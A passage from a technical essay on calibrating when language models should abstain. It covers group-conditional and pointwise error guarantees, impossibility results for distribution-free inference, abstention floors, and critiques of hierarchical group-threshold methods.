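The stability-compensated method of Wang and colleagues starts with a safe threshold and loosens it to accept more answers. In their test of Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA with a 20% target error rate, loosening the threshold added 10.28 answers for every 100 questions, and 2.40 of them were wrong. The error rate among the added answers was therefore 23.37%, above the target, although the rate among all accepted answers was only 7.76%. Users cannot tell the added answers from those that met the original threshold.

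*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* gives a similar breakdown by score. In one setting, about 10% to 11% of the approvals nearest the cut-off were wrong, compared with 0.1% in the best-scoring tenth of cases.

Hard questions tend to have higher uncertainty scores, so their accepted answers often score close to the threshold. The main experiment of Salem and colleagues defines the hard group as the third of questions with the highest scores. With Qwen3-4B and no shift, the threshold accepted about 85% of answers, and 7% of those were wrong. Roughly 18 of every 85 accepted answers must have come from the hard third. By the α/q argument, a third of those 18 could be wrong even with an overall error rate of 7%.

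A developer who knows which questions are hard can check whether borderline answers explain the gap by comparing error rates between groups for accepted answers with similar scores. If the rates are about the same, a stricter threshold for all questions will reduce errors on hard ones. If answers to hard questions are still wrong more often, the developer needs separate thresholds or a better score. If even the lowest-scoring answers to hard questions are often wrong, no threshold on that score will help. The counts in the invented example can't distinguish these cases because they don't include individual scores.

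### When a good average protects every group

The problem disappears if

$$e_g(u) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every group } g \text{ and every accepted score } u \le t.$$

Each group's selective risk is the average of $e_g(u)$ over its accepted answers, and since each of these values is at most α, so is their average. The overall risk is a weighted average of the group risks, so it is also at most α for any mix of groups. These bounds still hold if the scores within a group change, for example because users ask harder questions of the same kind, as long as each score still corresponds to the same error probability in that group.

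A score can meet the target in the population as a whole but miss it for hard questions. In the example with 100 answers that share a score, the pooled error probability is 5.8%, which is below the 10% target, but the error probability for hard questions is 40%. However, requiring the score to meet the target within each group is stricter than a group guarantee needs, because a group can have an error rate of 5% even if its borderline answers are wrong 20% of the time.

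Calibration methods for selective risk don't check this condition, because they count errors among all accepted answers. To estimate $e_g(u)$ directly, a developer would need many labelled answers near each score in each group. Even if the condition holds, $e_g(u)$ is an average over the questions in a group that share a score, and some of those questions can have a much higher chance of error than others.

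### The case for a population average

A company may reasonably care only about the average error rate if each wrong answer costs it the same to correct, whoever asked the question, and the mix of questions is stable. Its costs then depend on the total number of errors, so they stay the same if it prevents one error on a hard question and causes one on an easy question.

A limit on every group's error rate could even make such a company worse off. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 unit, a wrong answer is worth $-c$ units, and an abstention is worth 0. The 100 accepted answers to hard questions in the example are then worth $60 - 40c$ units in total, which is positive if $c$ is below 1.5. If $c$ is 1, the company gains 20 units from these answers, although 40% of them are wrong. A 10% limit on the error rate for hard questions would prevent the company from accepting all 100.

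Even when all errors cost the same, the average error rate is a poor way to choose the threshold, though it predicts the total cost of errors well if the mix of questions is stable. An answer with error probability $p$ has an expected value of $(1-p) - cp$, so the company should give it only if $p$ is below $1/(1+c)$. This limit applies to each answer, as in the older approach that assigns a penalty to each error and each rejection. If $c$ is 9, the limit is 10%. In the example, the easy answers are then worth $686 - 9 \times 14 = 560$ units and the hard ones $60 - 9 \times 40 = -300$. The system's average error rate is well below 10%, but the company would raise its gain from 260 to 560 units if it withheld every answer to a hard question.

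A more practical argument for averages is that certifying them takes fewer labels. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many accepted answers a developer needs for an 80% chance of certifying an error rate of at most 10%, with a 5% failure probability, when the true rate is 5%. A single group needs 179. With fifty groups, each needs 450, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407. A developer with a few thousand labelled questions may be able to certify only the overall rate. Priye and colleagues still think an overall guarantee is often not enough, because a system that is safe on average may be unsafe for one group of patients or for one of the tools an AI agent can use.

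Another reply is that a developer can limit errors in every difficulty group by having the model answer fewer questions. Salem and colleagues compared their method, which sets a threshold for each difficulty group, with a single threshold that accepted the same share of answers. Without a distribution shift, the two did about equally well. For Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the worst group's error rate exceeded the target in 1% to 2% of trials with either method. They conclude that the usual single threshold had much higher failure rates mostly because it let the model answer too many questions.

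This result is less reassuring for people who ask hard questions. Both models answered about 48% of questions in this comparison. If the hard group is the third of questions with the highest scores, a single threshold that accepts the lowest 48% of scores rejects every hard question, so the system makes no errors on them because it never answers them. The developer would also have needed to know which answer rate was safe, and the experiment took that rate from the method with group thresholds.

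Even when the mix of easy and hard questions is stable across the population, it can differ from user to user. In the invented example, when the system answers, it is wrong 2% of the time for a user who asks only easy questions and 40% of the time for a user who asks only hard ones. The company can offset one user's errors with another's correct answers, but that doesn't help the user who gets the errors.

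## Why no method can promise the error rate for every single question

A user who asks a question wants to know how likely the answer is to be wrong. A pointwise guarantee would bound this probability for every question. But without assumptions about the data, no useful method can give such a guarantee. The classical proofs concern prediction sets, and a similar argument applies to a language model that can abstain.

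### The impossibility for prediction intervals

Barber and colleagues describe a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, for example by 10 to 15 mmHg. If the doctor's ranges are right for 95% of patients on average, they could still be wrong for every patient under 25. A pointwise guarantee rules this out. Let $C(x)$ be the set of outcomes that a method predicts for input $x$, based on $n$ data points. The guarantee is

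$$P(Y \in C(x) \mid X = x) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every distribution and almost every } x,$$

where "almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero.

Vovk proved that this demand is too strong, as did Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*. If the outcome is a number, the intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring. Vovk's proof is by contradiction:

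1. Suppose that throughout some region of inputs, the method gives intervals shorter than some fixed length, with a probability clearly above α.
2. Shrink the region until all $n$ data points will almost certainly fall outside it.
3. Change the distribution inside the region only, so that outcomes there spread evenly over an enormous range.
4. The data almost never reveal the change, so the method still gives short intervals about as often as before. These nearly always miss the outcome, so the method misses with a probability above α and breaks its guarantee.

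An unseen input may behave unlike all its neighbours, and no finite data set can rule this out. A method that must be safe in every case therefore has to treat each new input as a possible exception, even when the real data contain no exceptions.

If the list of possible answers is finite, each one must be in the set with probability at least $1-\alpha$, even if it is implausible. For a multiple-choice question with four options and an α of 10%, the set therefore contains at least 3.6 options on average. A method can reach this limit without using the question, by listing all four options 90% of the time and none the other 10%.

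### Every subgroup above a given size

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to meet. It applies to every possible group that makes up at least a share γ of the population. If α is 5% and γ is 10%, the doctor's ranges would have to be right for 95% of patients in any group that makes up at least a tenth of the population.

A stricter average guarantee is enough for this. As with errors among accepted answers, a group's miss rate is at most the overall rate divided by the group's share. If a method misses the outcome with probability at most $\alpha\gamma$ overall, its miss rate in any group with a share of at least $\gamma$ is at most $\alpha\gamma/\gamma = \alpha$. In the doctor's case, 99.5% coverage overall guarantees 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population.

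Higher coverage requires longer intervals. If outcomes vary around the prediction with the same normal distribution everywhere, a 99.5% interval is 43% longer than a 95% interval. Protecting every group that makes up 1% of cases requires 99.95% coverage, which makes the intervals 78% longer than at 95%.

Barber and colleagues proved that essentially nothing better exists. Let $L(1-a)$ be the shortest average length that someone who knew the distribution could achieve with coverage $1-a$. If no single input has positive probability, any method with the relaxed guarantee satisfies

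$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length}] \ge \inf_{0 \le c \le 1} \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\, L(1-c\alpha\gamma).$$

Setting $c=1$ gives the length of the stricter-average method. A smaller $c$ gives a variant that uses even longer intervals but occasionally outputs an empty set at random.

Informally, when each input occurs only once, the data can't show whether the outcomes contain random noise or follow a fixed but erratic rule that assigns one outcome to each input. Under a fixed rule, the inputs that the method gets wrong are themselves a group. If we add other inputs until this group makes up a share $\gamma$ of all inputs, its miss rate is the overall miss rate divided by $\gamma$. To keep this at or below $\alpha$, the overall miss rate must be at most $\alpha\gamma$.

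### What a restricted family of groups makes possible

The proof depends on allowing every conceivable group. A patient probably cares more about similar patients than about an arbitrary tenth of the population, so Barber and colleagues also considered guarantees for a family of groups fixed in advance. One such family is the set of all balls, each containing the patients within some distance of a given point.

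Their method computes a separate cut-off for each group in the family, provided the group has enough calibration points. For a new input, it uses the most conservative cut-off among the groups that contain the input. This guarantees coverage in every large enough group for any choice of family, but a rich family can make the intervals too long to be useful.

The VC dimension of a family of groups measures its richness. It is the largest number of points for which every subset can be picked out by some group that contains those points and none of the others. Balls in $d$ dimensions have a VC dimension of $d+1$. If the VC dimension is far below $\gamma n/\log^2 n$, the intervals are nearly as short as the method could make them if it knew the distribution. Barber and colleagues proved that if the VC dimension is at least $2n+2$, no method that is valid for all exchangeable data improves on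 the stricter average. This is a slightly stronger requirement than validity for independent draws, for which they could prove the result only when the VC dimension is far above $n^2$.

These conditions matter for text. Suppose a developer represents each question by 4,096 numbers from a language model's internal state and wants a guarantee for every ball in that space. These balls have a VC dimension of 4,097, well above the limit of 2,002 for 1,000 calibration points. But a list of 20 named groups has a VC dimension of at most 4.

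### From prediction sets to abstention

These theorems don't cover abstention. The derivation below adapts Vovk's proof to include it and is not one of the published results.

Two worlds could differ only in how the model performs in a small region of prompts around one that almost never recurs. The region makes up one in a million of all prompts, and the model is right on every prompt there in the first world and wrong on every one in the second. The chance that at least one of 1,000 independently drawn calibration questions falls in the region is at most 0.1%. If none does, the calibration data look the same in both worlds. The probability that the system answers a given prompt in the region, rather than abstaining, therefore differs by at most 0.1 percentage points between the two worlds.

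A pointwise guarantee can bound either of two probabilities:

- **Joint risk for each prompt.** The system must answer wrongly with probability at most α. In the second world, every answer in the region is wrong, so the system may answer a prompt there with probability at most α. In the first world, it can answer with probability at most α plus 0.1%. With a 10% target, it abstains about 90% of the time, although the model is always right there. Answering a random 10% of prompts would do as well.
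- **Selective risk for each prompt.** Given that the system answers, the answer must be wrong with probability at most α. In the second world this probability is 1 whenever the system can answer at all, so it must never answer. In the first world, it can answer with probability at most 0.1%.

The same reasoning applies to any rare prompt, and as the region shrinks, the 0.1% goes to zero. A low uncertainty score doesn't help, because a distribution-free guarantee must also hold if the model is confidently wrong on exactly these prompts.

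Vovk points out that when prompts do recur, a method can restrict itself to the data points with the same input. For example, a help desk that receives the same few hundred questions every week could check each answer directly.

Between these extremes, Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, studied how often inputs must repeat before data can narrow down the average outcome at an input, such as a model's error probability on a prompt. They found that the answer depends on how the number of distinct inputs that account for most of the probability compares with $n^2$, where $n$ is the sample size. If that number is far above $n^2$, hardly any input appears twice in the sample, and confidence intervals can't shrink towards zero width however large $n$ is. If it is far below $n^2$, the intervals can shrink towards zero width, even if most inputs never appear in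 the sample. With 1,000 calibration questions, the boundary is around a million distinct prompts. If all million were equally likely, there would be a 39% chance that at least one prompt appeared more than once. Even below the boundary, their intervals are valid only on average over new inputs.

Barber (2020) showed in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that when inputs never repeat, even this average version is nearly useless for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of error on every question. A method gives an upper limit on this chance for each question and guarantees, for any distribution, that 90% of its limits are correct on average. By Barber's theorem, the range from 0 to the limit must also contain the actual outcome 90% of the time, where an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. Only a limit of 100% includes an error. Errors happen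 20% of the time, and the range can miss the outcome only 10% of the time, so at least half of the limits must be 100%, however many calibration questions there are.

### When each prompt is simply right or wrong

With deterministic decoding, a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If the answer key is also fixed, the probability that this answer is wrong is either 0 or 1. For a fixed threshold, any pointwise bound below 100%, such as 10%, would therefore require that the system never give a wrong answer.

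If the error rate is averaged over calibration sets, a system could still meet a joint target of 10% on a prompt that the model gets wrong, provided only one calibration set in ten produces a threshold that accepts the wrong answer. This doesn't help a user once the threshold is fixed.

A single prompt can have an error probability between 0 and 1 if the model samples its answers at random, or if the same words have different correct answers for different users. In the first case, a developer who knows the correct answer can estimate the error probability by running the prompt many times. Without the correct answer, repeated runs only show how much the model's answers vary.

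In the deterministic case, "this answer has a 10% chance of being wrong" can only describe a group of answers or someone's degree of belief. An answer belongs to many groups with different error rates, as in the earlier example of 100 answers with the same score, and none of these rates is the error probability of that one answer.

### Assumptions that open a way out

If a developer knows how smooth the error probability is, meaning how quickly it can change between similar questions, they can use labelled questions to learn about similar new ones. Lei and Wasserman divide the input space into small cells and guarantee coverage within each cell. Under regularity conditions, coverage at each input approaches the target level as the amount of data grows and the cells shrink.

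This takes a lot of data when inputs have many dimensions. Under a standard smoothness condition, which limits how steeply a function can change, Barber gives an estimation error proportional to $n^{-1/(2+d)}$ from $n$ data points in $d$ dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data.

Data can't confirm the smoothness assumption either, because a finite sample can miss a sudden change in a small region. Barber also cites a result that confidence intervals at a fixed point cannot adapt to an unknown degree of smoothness. For language, the assumption is doubtful, since adding "not" to a question can reverse the correct answer. If each answer is simply right or wrong, smoothness means the model gets sufficiently similar prompts either all right or all wrong.

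Suppose the uncertainty score is well specified, meaning that all questions with the same score have the same error probability. The developer could estimate this probability at each score and accept answers only at scores where it is at most α. Kotte notes that the classical theory of the reject option already shows that the best rule puts a threshold on the error probability given the score. Kotte also concludes that if the score carries no information and the base risk is above the target, the only valid distribution-free rule is to abstain on every question.

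Comparing error rates between groups with the same score can refute this assumption but can't confirm it for every question. When the model's answers are deterministic and the answer key is fixed, the assumption holds only if the score perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. The scores that Farquhar and colleagues tested fall well short of this.

Vovk mentions that useful pointwise prediction sets exist if the outcome is a linear function of the input plus normal noise. El-Yaniv and Wiener's guarantee of zero errors instead assumes that a perfect rule is available. Both assumptions would be hard to defend for open-ended questions to a language model.

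The easiest assumption to work with is that the guarantee has to cover only a limited family of groups, because this doesn't require assuming anything about how the data behave. Each group has a positive probability, so the developer can collect labelled questions from it and count the errors. Methods exist for listed groups and for broader classes of weighting functions, but neither kind guarantees an error rate for each individual question.

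### Bounds that hold for most inputs

Another option is to allow poor coverage at some inputs but limit their share. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) derives such a limit from Markov's inequality. If average coverage is at least $1-\alpha$, then coverage is at least $1-\alpha/\gamma$ for at least a share $1-\gamma$ of inputs. With 95% average coverage and $\gamma = 0.1$, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of 50% or more. The bound guarantees nothing when $\gamma \le \alpha$, so it is consistent with the impossibility theorem.

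The same inequality applies when a model can abstain. If selective risk is at most 10%, at most a fifth of accepted answers can be to questions the model has at least a 50% chance of getting wrong. But if the model's answer to each question is either certain to be right or certain to be wrong, this adds nothing to the original bound that at most a tenth of accepted answers are wrong.

Colombo gets a tighter bound by using the variance of coverage across inputs. With 95% average coverage and a variance of 0.01, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of 65% or more. On four datasets, Colombo estimated variances of 0.007 to 0.015 by checking coverage among each input's nearest neighbours.

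Much of this variance may be noise. On a dataset of about 2,000 US communities, the coverage estimate for each input averaged the outcomes of only about five neighbours. Even if coverage were exactly 95% everywhere, averages of five would have a variance of about 0.0095, and the estimated variances for this dataset were 0.007 to 0.010. The theorem also assumes a known limit on the estimation error at every input, which five yes-or-no outcomes can't provide.

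Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, set a target between the average and the pointwise guarantee. Let $r(x)$ be the miss rate at input $x$. Their starting point is the condition

$$\left(\mathbb{E}[r(X)^k]\right)^{1/k} \le \alpha.$$

With $k=1$, this is the ordinary average guarantee. A larger $k$ gives more weight to inputs with high miss rates, and as $k$ goes to infinity, the condition becomes pointwise. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs with a miss rate of at least $\epsilon$ is at most $(\alpha/\epsilon)^k$. If $\alpha$ is 10%, the share with a miss rate of at least 20% is at most 50% for $k=1$, 25% for $k=2$ and 12.5% for $k=3$.

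Even $k=2$ is hard to achieve for single inputs, because $r(x)^2$ is the probability of missing two independent outcomes at the same input and most datasets have only one outcome per input. Lee and Ren therefore replace the single input with a neighbourhood, such as a ball around a randomly chosen point. They group the calibration points into pairs, draw a random neighbourhood for each pair and look at the pairs whose points both fall inside. The cut-off must be cautious enough that the method rarely misses both outcomes. This gives an exact distribution-free guarantee for finite samples, but the miss rate it controls is an average over each neighbourhood.

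Small neighbourhoods require a lot of data. If each ball contains 10% of the population, only 1% of pairs have both points inside. With an α of 10% and $k=2$, the rule needs roughly 100 such pairs even if it never misses both outcomes, which means about 20,000 calibration points. If each ball contains 1% of the population, the rule needs about two million calibration points.

Lee and Ren tested the method on simulated data and a dataset of abalone, a kind of shellfish, but not on abstention. Their argument should carry over to joint risk, which is monotone in the threshold, but selective risk would need a different proof.

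## Separate guarantees for named groups of questions

A developer who worries about hard questions can calibrate one threshold on hard questions and another on easy ones, using the same calculations as for the whole population. But each group needs its own labelled questions, and the system has to withhold many answers in groups where the model is often wrong.

### One threshold per group

Suppose the developer assigns every question to exactly one group, using a rule fixed before calibration that doesn't depend on the correct answer. If the calibration questions are independent draws from the population, those in group $g$ are independent draws from that group. The binomial argument that Dong and Shinnou use for the whole population therefore also applies within the group, and the developer can run the same test on the group's accepted answers.

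In the invented example, the easy questions have 14 errors in 700 accepted answers, well below a 10% target. The hard questions have 40 errors in 100, so they need a stricter threshold.

If every group meets the target, so does the whole population, whatever the mix of groups. In their mixture-shift experiment, Salem and colleagues tried separate thresholds for groups of questions sorted by difficulty, as scored by another model. The share of trials that exceeded the target fell from 31% to 2% for Qwen3-4B, from 36% to 2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 39% to 7% for Gemma-3-4B. They don't report answer rates for this comparison, so part of the improvement may come from answering fewer questions.

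Guarantees that average over calibration sets can also be given for each group separately. Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove this in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* for any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Joint risk is such a loss, so the developer can apply the counting rule from conformal risk control to each group's questions alone. With 200 hard questions and a 10% target, the system may accept up to 19 wrong answers. It can therefore meet the target while answering about 48 of the hard questions and getting 40% of those answers wrong. A joint target for each group can thus leave the answers to hard questions as unreliable as before.

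### Groups with very little data

A group with too few calibration questions can get no answers at all. Suppose the joint target is 10%, a group has five calibration questions, and exactly one of six questions (these five and a new one) would get a wrong answer. By exchangeability, the new question is the one with the wrong answer with probability 1/6, and the developer then sees five correct calibration answers. If the rule then sets a threshold loose enough to let the wrong answer through, the system errs with probability 1/6, which exceeds the target. Aldirawi and Guo use this argument to show that a valid rule must choose full abstention even when all five calibration answers are right. A group needs at least nine calibration questions for a 10% joint target and at least 99 for a 1% target.

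For slightly larger groups, the rule is still stricter than the target requires. With 18 calibration questions and a 10% target, it allows no accepted errors, so joint risk is at most 1/19, or 5.3%. With 19 questions it allows one, and the limit rises to 2/20, or 10%.

Averages over calibration sets are also less informative for small groups. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) calibrates prediction sets separately by group, and its smallest group has 32 calibration points. With a 90% target, that group's prediction sets contain the true answer with probability 30/33, or 90.9%, averaged over possible calibration sets. But if the points are independent draws, the coverage from a single calibration set of 32 has a standard deviation of about five percentage points.

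*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that, in predictions of how Alzheimer's disease develops, calibrating each group separately gave too little coverage in 71% of high-risk subgroups, compared with 44% for a single calibration. In one rare group, the predicted range shrank to a fifth of the usual width and missed the patients' outcomes. The exact ranking rule should give wider ranges when data are scarce, so this result suggests that the data were not exchangeable or that the procedure departed from the rule.

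### Dividing δ among the groups

Suppose a hospital tests 20 groups, each at a δ of 5%. If all 20 are unsafe, one may still pass on average. This may be acceptable to a patient who cares only about their own group. But if the hospital wants to state that every group it certifies meets the target, it should test each at 5%/20, or 0.25%. Certifying a 10% error rate at one preset threshold then requires 57 error-free answers per group instead of 29, or 1,140 in total.

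If the hospital tries 100 thresholds per group and divides δ among them as well, the minimum rises from 57 to 101 error-free answers per group. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order instead keeps it at 57.

The division is necessary because the hospital switches the system on for the groups that pass and leaves the others out. If the hospital would launch only when all 20 groups pass, it can test each one at the full 5%, because a launch would then require any unsafe group to pass its own test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Each group then needs only 29 error-free answers, but if one group fails, the hospital can't launch the system for any of them.

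### How much each group must leave unanswered

The minimum abstention rate for a whole population also applies within a group. Errors here count as 0 or 1. The model in the example gets 120 of the 200 hard questions wrong. An ideal score would withhold only wrong answers. After it withholds $w$ of them, $120-w$ of the remaining $200-w$ answers are wrong, so a 10% target requires

$$120 - w \le 0.1\,(200 - w), \quad \text{which gives} \quad w \ge 111.1.$$

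The system has to abstain on at least 55.6% of hard questions. For any group with base risk μ above α, the minimum abstention rate is $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$, the same formula as for the whole population.

Kotte proves that no rule can abstain less than this minimum, and that a score reaches it by ranking every wrong answer above every right one. When errors are 0 or 1, any further abstention comes from imperfect ranking or from the safety margin in calibration.

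The developer's original threshold withholds answers to 50% of hard questions. If the example's counts are the true rates, no score could meet the 10% target for hard questions at that answer rate. Easy questions require no abstention because their base risk of 5% is already below the target. Meeting the target in both groups requires abstaining on at least 11.1% of all questions, compared with 6.7% for a target on the whole population.

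The base risk is an estimate. With 200 labelled hard questions, Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence is 8.7 percentage points, so the data support a floor of at least 46%.

Kotte calculated floors for several real datasets. The table shows them for a 10% target, with the average over five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and the results for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models tested.

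| Task | Five-model average | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ Open (factual questions) | 78.2% | 82.2% | 66.7% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.9% | 50.0% | 18.9% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 46.2% | 47.8% | 20.0% |
| MMLU, humanities | 25.9% | 27.8% | 7.8% |
| CoNLL (finding names in news) | 28.4% | 35.6% | 15.6% |
| Extracting data into a set format | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On two other name-finding tasks, the average floors were 42.2% and 48.9%. Name-finding errors can be partial, but the floor still holds because no output has a loss above 1.

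A tutoring system built on one of the smaller models would have to refuse nearly half of the science questions and a quarter of the humanities questions, even with a perfect score. A more accurate model can lower these refusal rates, but a better calibration method can't.

### Falling back on larger groups

With many small groups, a developer will often find no threshold to certify. Salem and colleagues deal with this by arranging the groups in a tree, so that a question can fall back on a larger group:

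1. The root of the tree contains all questions, its branches are subjects, and the leaves are difficulty levels within each subject. The developer drops groups with fewer than 30 calibration questions and divides δ equally among those that remain.
2. Starting with the leaves, the developer looks for the loosest threshold whose Clopper–Pearson bound meets the target. A group without one stays uncertified.
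3. Before calibrating a parent group, the developer removes every calibration question that a certified group below it would answer.
4. In use, the system compares a new question's score with the threshold for its leaf. If the leaf has no threshold or the score is too high, the system tries the parent, and so on up to the root. If no threshold accepts the answer, it abstains.

The invented example shows why the third step matters. Suppose the easy group has a threshold that accepts the same 700 answers as before, and the hard group has no threshold. Across all 1,000 questions, the root's threshold accepts 800 answers, 6.75% of which are wrong. The easy group already answers 700 of those questions, so the root adds only 100 hard answers, and 40 of those are wrong. A developer who calibrates the root on the 300 leftover questions sees this 40% error rate and has to find a stricter threshold.

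Removing questions creates a dependence, because thresholds that the developer chose with the same data determine which questions remain. Salem and colleagues therefore describe a version that splits the calibration set and uses a separate part for each level of the tree. The questions that remain at one level then depend only on thresholds chosen with other data, but each level has fewer questions for calibration.

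Their main experiments use the whole calibration set at every level. They bound the extra failure probability using the chance that adding the new question to the calibration set would change whether the system answers it. By leaving out one question at a time, they estimated this chance at below 0.5% on average but up to 34% in the worst case on ARC-Challenge. Splitting the calibration set across levels lowered the answer rate there by 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points, which seems a small loss for a developer who wants a proof. In simulations with deeper trees, splitting lowered the answer rate by up to about 14 points.

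The fallback also weakens the guarantee for the smallest groups, because the bound at the root covers all the leftover answers accepted there together, not each group separately. Suppose the root accepts 100 answers, including 10 from a small uncertified group. If 9 of those 10 are wrong and the other 90 answers are all right, the root's error rate is 9%, which is within the target, but the small group's error rate is 90%.

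The same can happen in a certified group when its own threshold rejects an answer and the root accepts it. The bounds cover the answers accepted at each level, not all the answers a group receives, although Salem and colleagues describe their result as simultaneous risk control for every group. To guarantee a group's error rate, the system would have to abstain whenever the group's own threshold doesn't accept the answer.

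### Fewer answers, and some doubts about the evidence

Salem and colleagues tested the tree on ARC-Challenge with the same three models, 10% target and δ of 5% as in their mixture-shift experiment, but without a shift. They again used 500 random splits into calibration and test halves. The third column below shows the highest answer rate the abstention floor allows for the whole set.

| Model | Base risk | Highest possible answer rate | Answered, one threshold | Answered, tree | Wrong, one threshold | Wrong, tree |
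|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 97.1% | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 91.6% | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.3% | 86.3% | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

Qwen3-4B's answer rate fell by 37 points. When the team ran the tree without dividing δ among its five groups, the model answered 58.4% of questions, so the division accounts for about 11 points of the fall. The group thresholds and the calibration on leftovers account for the rest. The error rate of 1.8% is far below the target, so the system withheld many answers it could have given.

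On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B had base risks above 56% and answered almost no questions under any method. A model with a base risk of 56% needs to abstain on only 51% of questions, so a better score might have let them answer many more. Llama-3.1-8B answered 9.1% of questions with a single threshold and 2.7% with the tree, and the risk in its worst group still exceeded the target by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

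The difficulty groups in the main experiments are a poor test of separate thresholds. They are thirds of the uncertainty score, so two questions with the same score belong to the same group. Separate thresholds are most useful when the same score means a low risk for one kind of question and a high risk for another, which can't happen with these groups. If the system accepts all the easy answers, some of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, its three thresholds have the same effect as a single threshold. This is probably why a single threshold with the same answer rate did about as well. Dividing questions by score does have one benefit, which is that very confident answers can no longer offset errors among borderline ones.

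The proof also wrongly assumes that each group's threshold was fixed in advance. The method actually tests 100 thresholds per group and keeps the loosest one that passes, so the guarantee is unproved even when the developer splits the sample. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order would repair this. Dividing δ among the 100 thresholds would also work, but each of the five groups would then need 88 error-free answers instead of 44. Either way, the minimum group size of 30 is too low, because a group with 30 to 43 calibration questions can never pass but still uses up a share of δ.

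With the single threshold, Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% target in 11% of trials. The uncorrected search and noise in the test sets are more likely explanations than the one Salem and colleagues give, which is that the small calibration sets make the Clopper–Pearson bound loose. The bound is valid at any sample size, and a looser bound leads to a stricter threshold.

Qwen3-4B gave about 500 answers per test half. If its true risk were 9%, which meets the target, noise would still push the measured error rate above 10% in about 19% of trials. The calibration and test halves also came from the same pool, so an unusually low number of errors in one half meant more in the other. We therefore can't tell from the 11% how often the threshold was truly unsafe.

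When the team halved δ and changed nothing else, the figure dropped to 5.4%, while the answer rate fell by only two points. This suggests many violations were narrow. With the tree, no trial exceeded the target for Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B. But the average error rate was 2%, so this result is only weak evidence that the guarantee works near the 10% limit.

### Who chooses the groups

Someone has to list the groups before calibration, and that list determines whom the guarantee protects. In the example, a developer who merges easy and hard questions can report an error rate of 6.75% without mentioning the 40% error rate on hard questions. Finer groups make such failures visible but require more labelled questions.

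The system must also recognise a question's group when it arrives. Subject and language are often easy to detect, but a user's question doesn't come with a difficulty label. If a classifier assigns the groups, the guarantee applies to the classifier's labels. Suppose the system accepts 725 answers to questions labelled easy, but 25 of those questions are actually hard. If all 25 answers are wrong, along with 14 others, the error rate for the group is 5.4%, and the group passes.

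A limit on errors doesn't limit refusals. A system that refuses every question in Spanish meets any error target for Spanish speakers, and the worst-group measure of Salem and colleagues leaves out groups that get no answers. They also advise developers to monitor each group's answer rate. Jones and colleagues left the fairness of unequal answer rates as an open problem. The abstention floor makes this problem hard to solve. To answer easy and hard questions at the same rate in the example, the system would have to refuse at least 55.6% of easy questions too, although the model gets 95% of them right.

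Casacuberta and Kanade's *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (2025) directly limits how often a system can abstain on yes-or-no questions. The developer chooses a class of simple abstaining classifiers that make no errors when they answer. For each group, the system may abstain only slightly more often than the class's best classifier for that group. The groups can overlap.

Their method trains a predictor whose stated probabilities are accurate on average, both overall and within combinations of groups and simple classifiers. The system abstains when the probability of "yes" is between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. The guarantees weaken as a group gets rarer. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and a group makes up 2% of the population, the system may be wrong on up to half of the group's questions, and its abstention rate on them may be 50 percentage points higher than the best classifier's.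 It is unclear how well the method would work for a language model, because it was designed for learning a classifier from data and the experiments use synthetic data.

### Questions that belong to several groups

A question can be medical, in Spanish and from a teenager at once. The developer could treat every combination as a separate group, but ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations. If a δ of 5% is divided equally among them, each combination needs 95 error-free answers to certify an error rate of at most 10% at a preset threshold, or 97,280 answers in total.

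Alternatively, the developer can calibrate one threshold for each of the ten features and give an answer only if it passes the threshold of every group the question belongs to. This works for joint risk because adding a threshold never raises that risk. Aldirawi and Guo prove the corresponding result for prediction sets, where the system combines the candidate answers from all the groups. They also show that this can be more cautious than the targets require, even with unlimited data.

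Selective risk, the error rate among the answers a system gives, can rise when the system rejects more answers. Suppose the medical threshold accepts 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. Half of the 100 are in Spanish, and the stricter Spanish threshold rejects 40 of those, all of them correct. The system now gives 60 medical answers, of which 10 are still wrong, so the error rate rises from 10% to 16.7%.

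To avoid this, the developer can test rules that each set a threshold for every group, in an order fixed in advance. They certify a rule only if the answers it accepts pass the binomial test in every group, and they stop at the first rule that fails. Each test can use the full δ, as with the hospital that launches only when all groups pass. But the group with the fewest labelled questions or the least informative score limits the answer rate for every group.

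When groups overlap, every group can meet the target error rate while the whole population exceeds it. Suppose a system gives 100 answers. Ten are medical but not in Spanish, ten are in Spanish but not medical, and 80 are both. If nine answers in each set of ten are wrong and none of the 80 are, then 9 of 90 medical answers and 9 of 90 Spanish answers are wrong. Both groups have an error rate of 10%, but the overall rate is 18%. Aldirawi and Guo recommend adding the whole population to the list of groups.

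### Groups nobody listed

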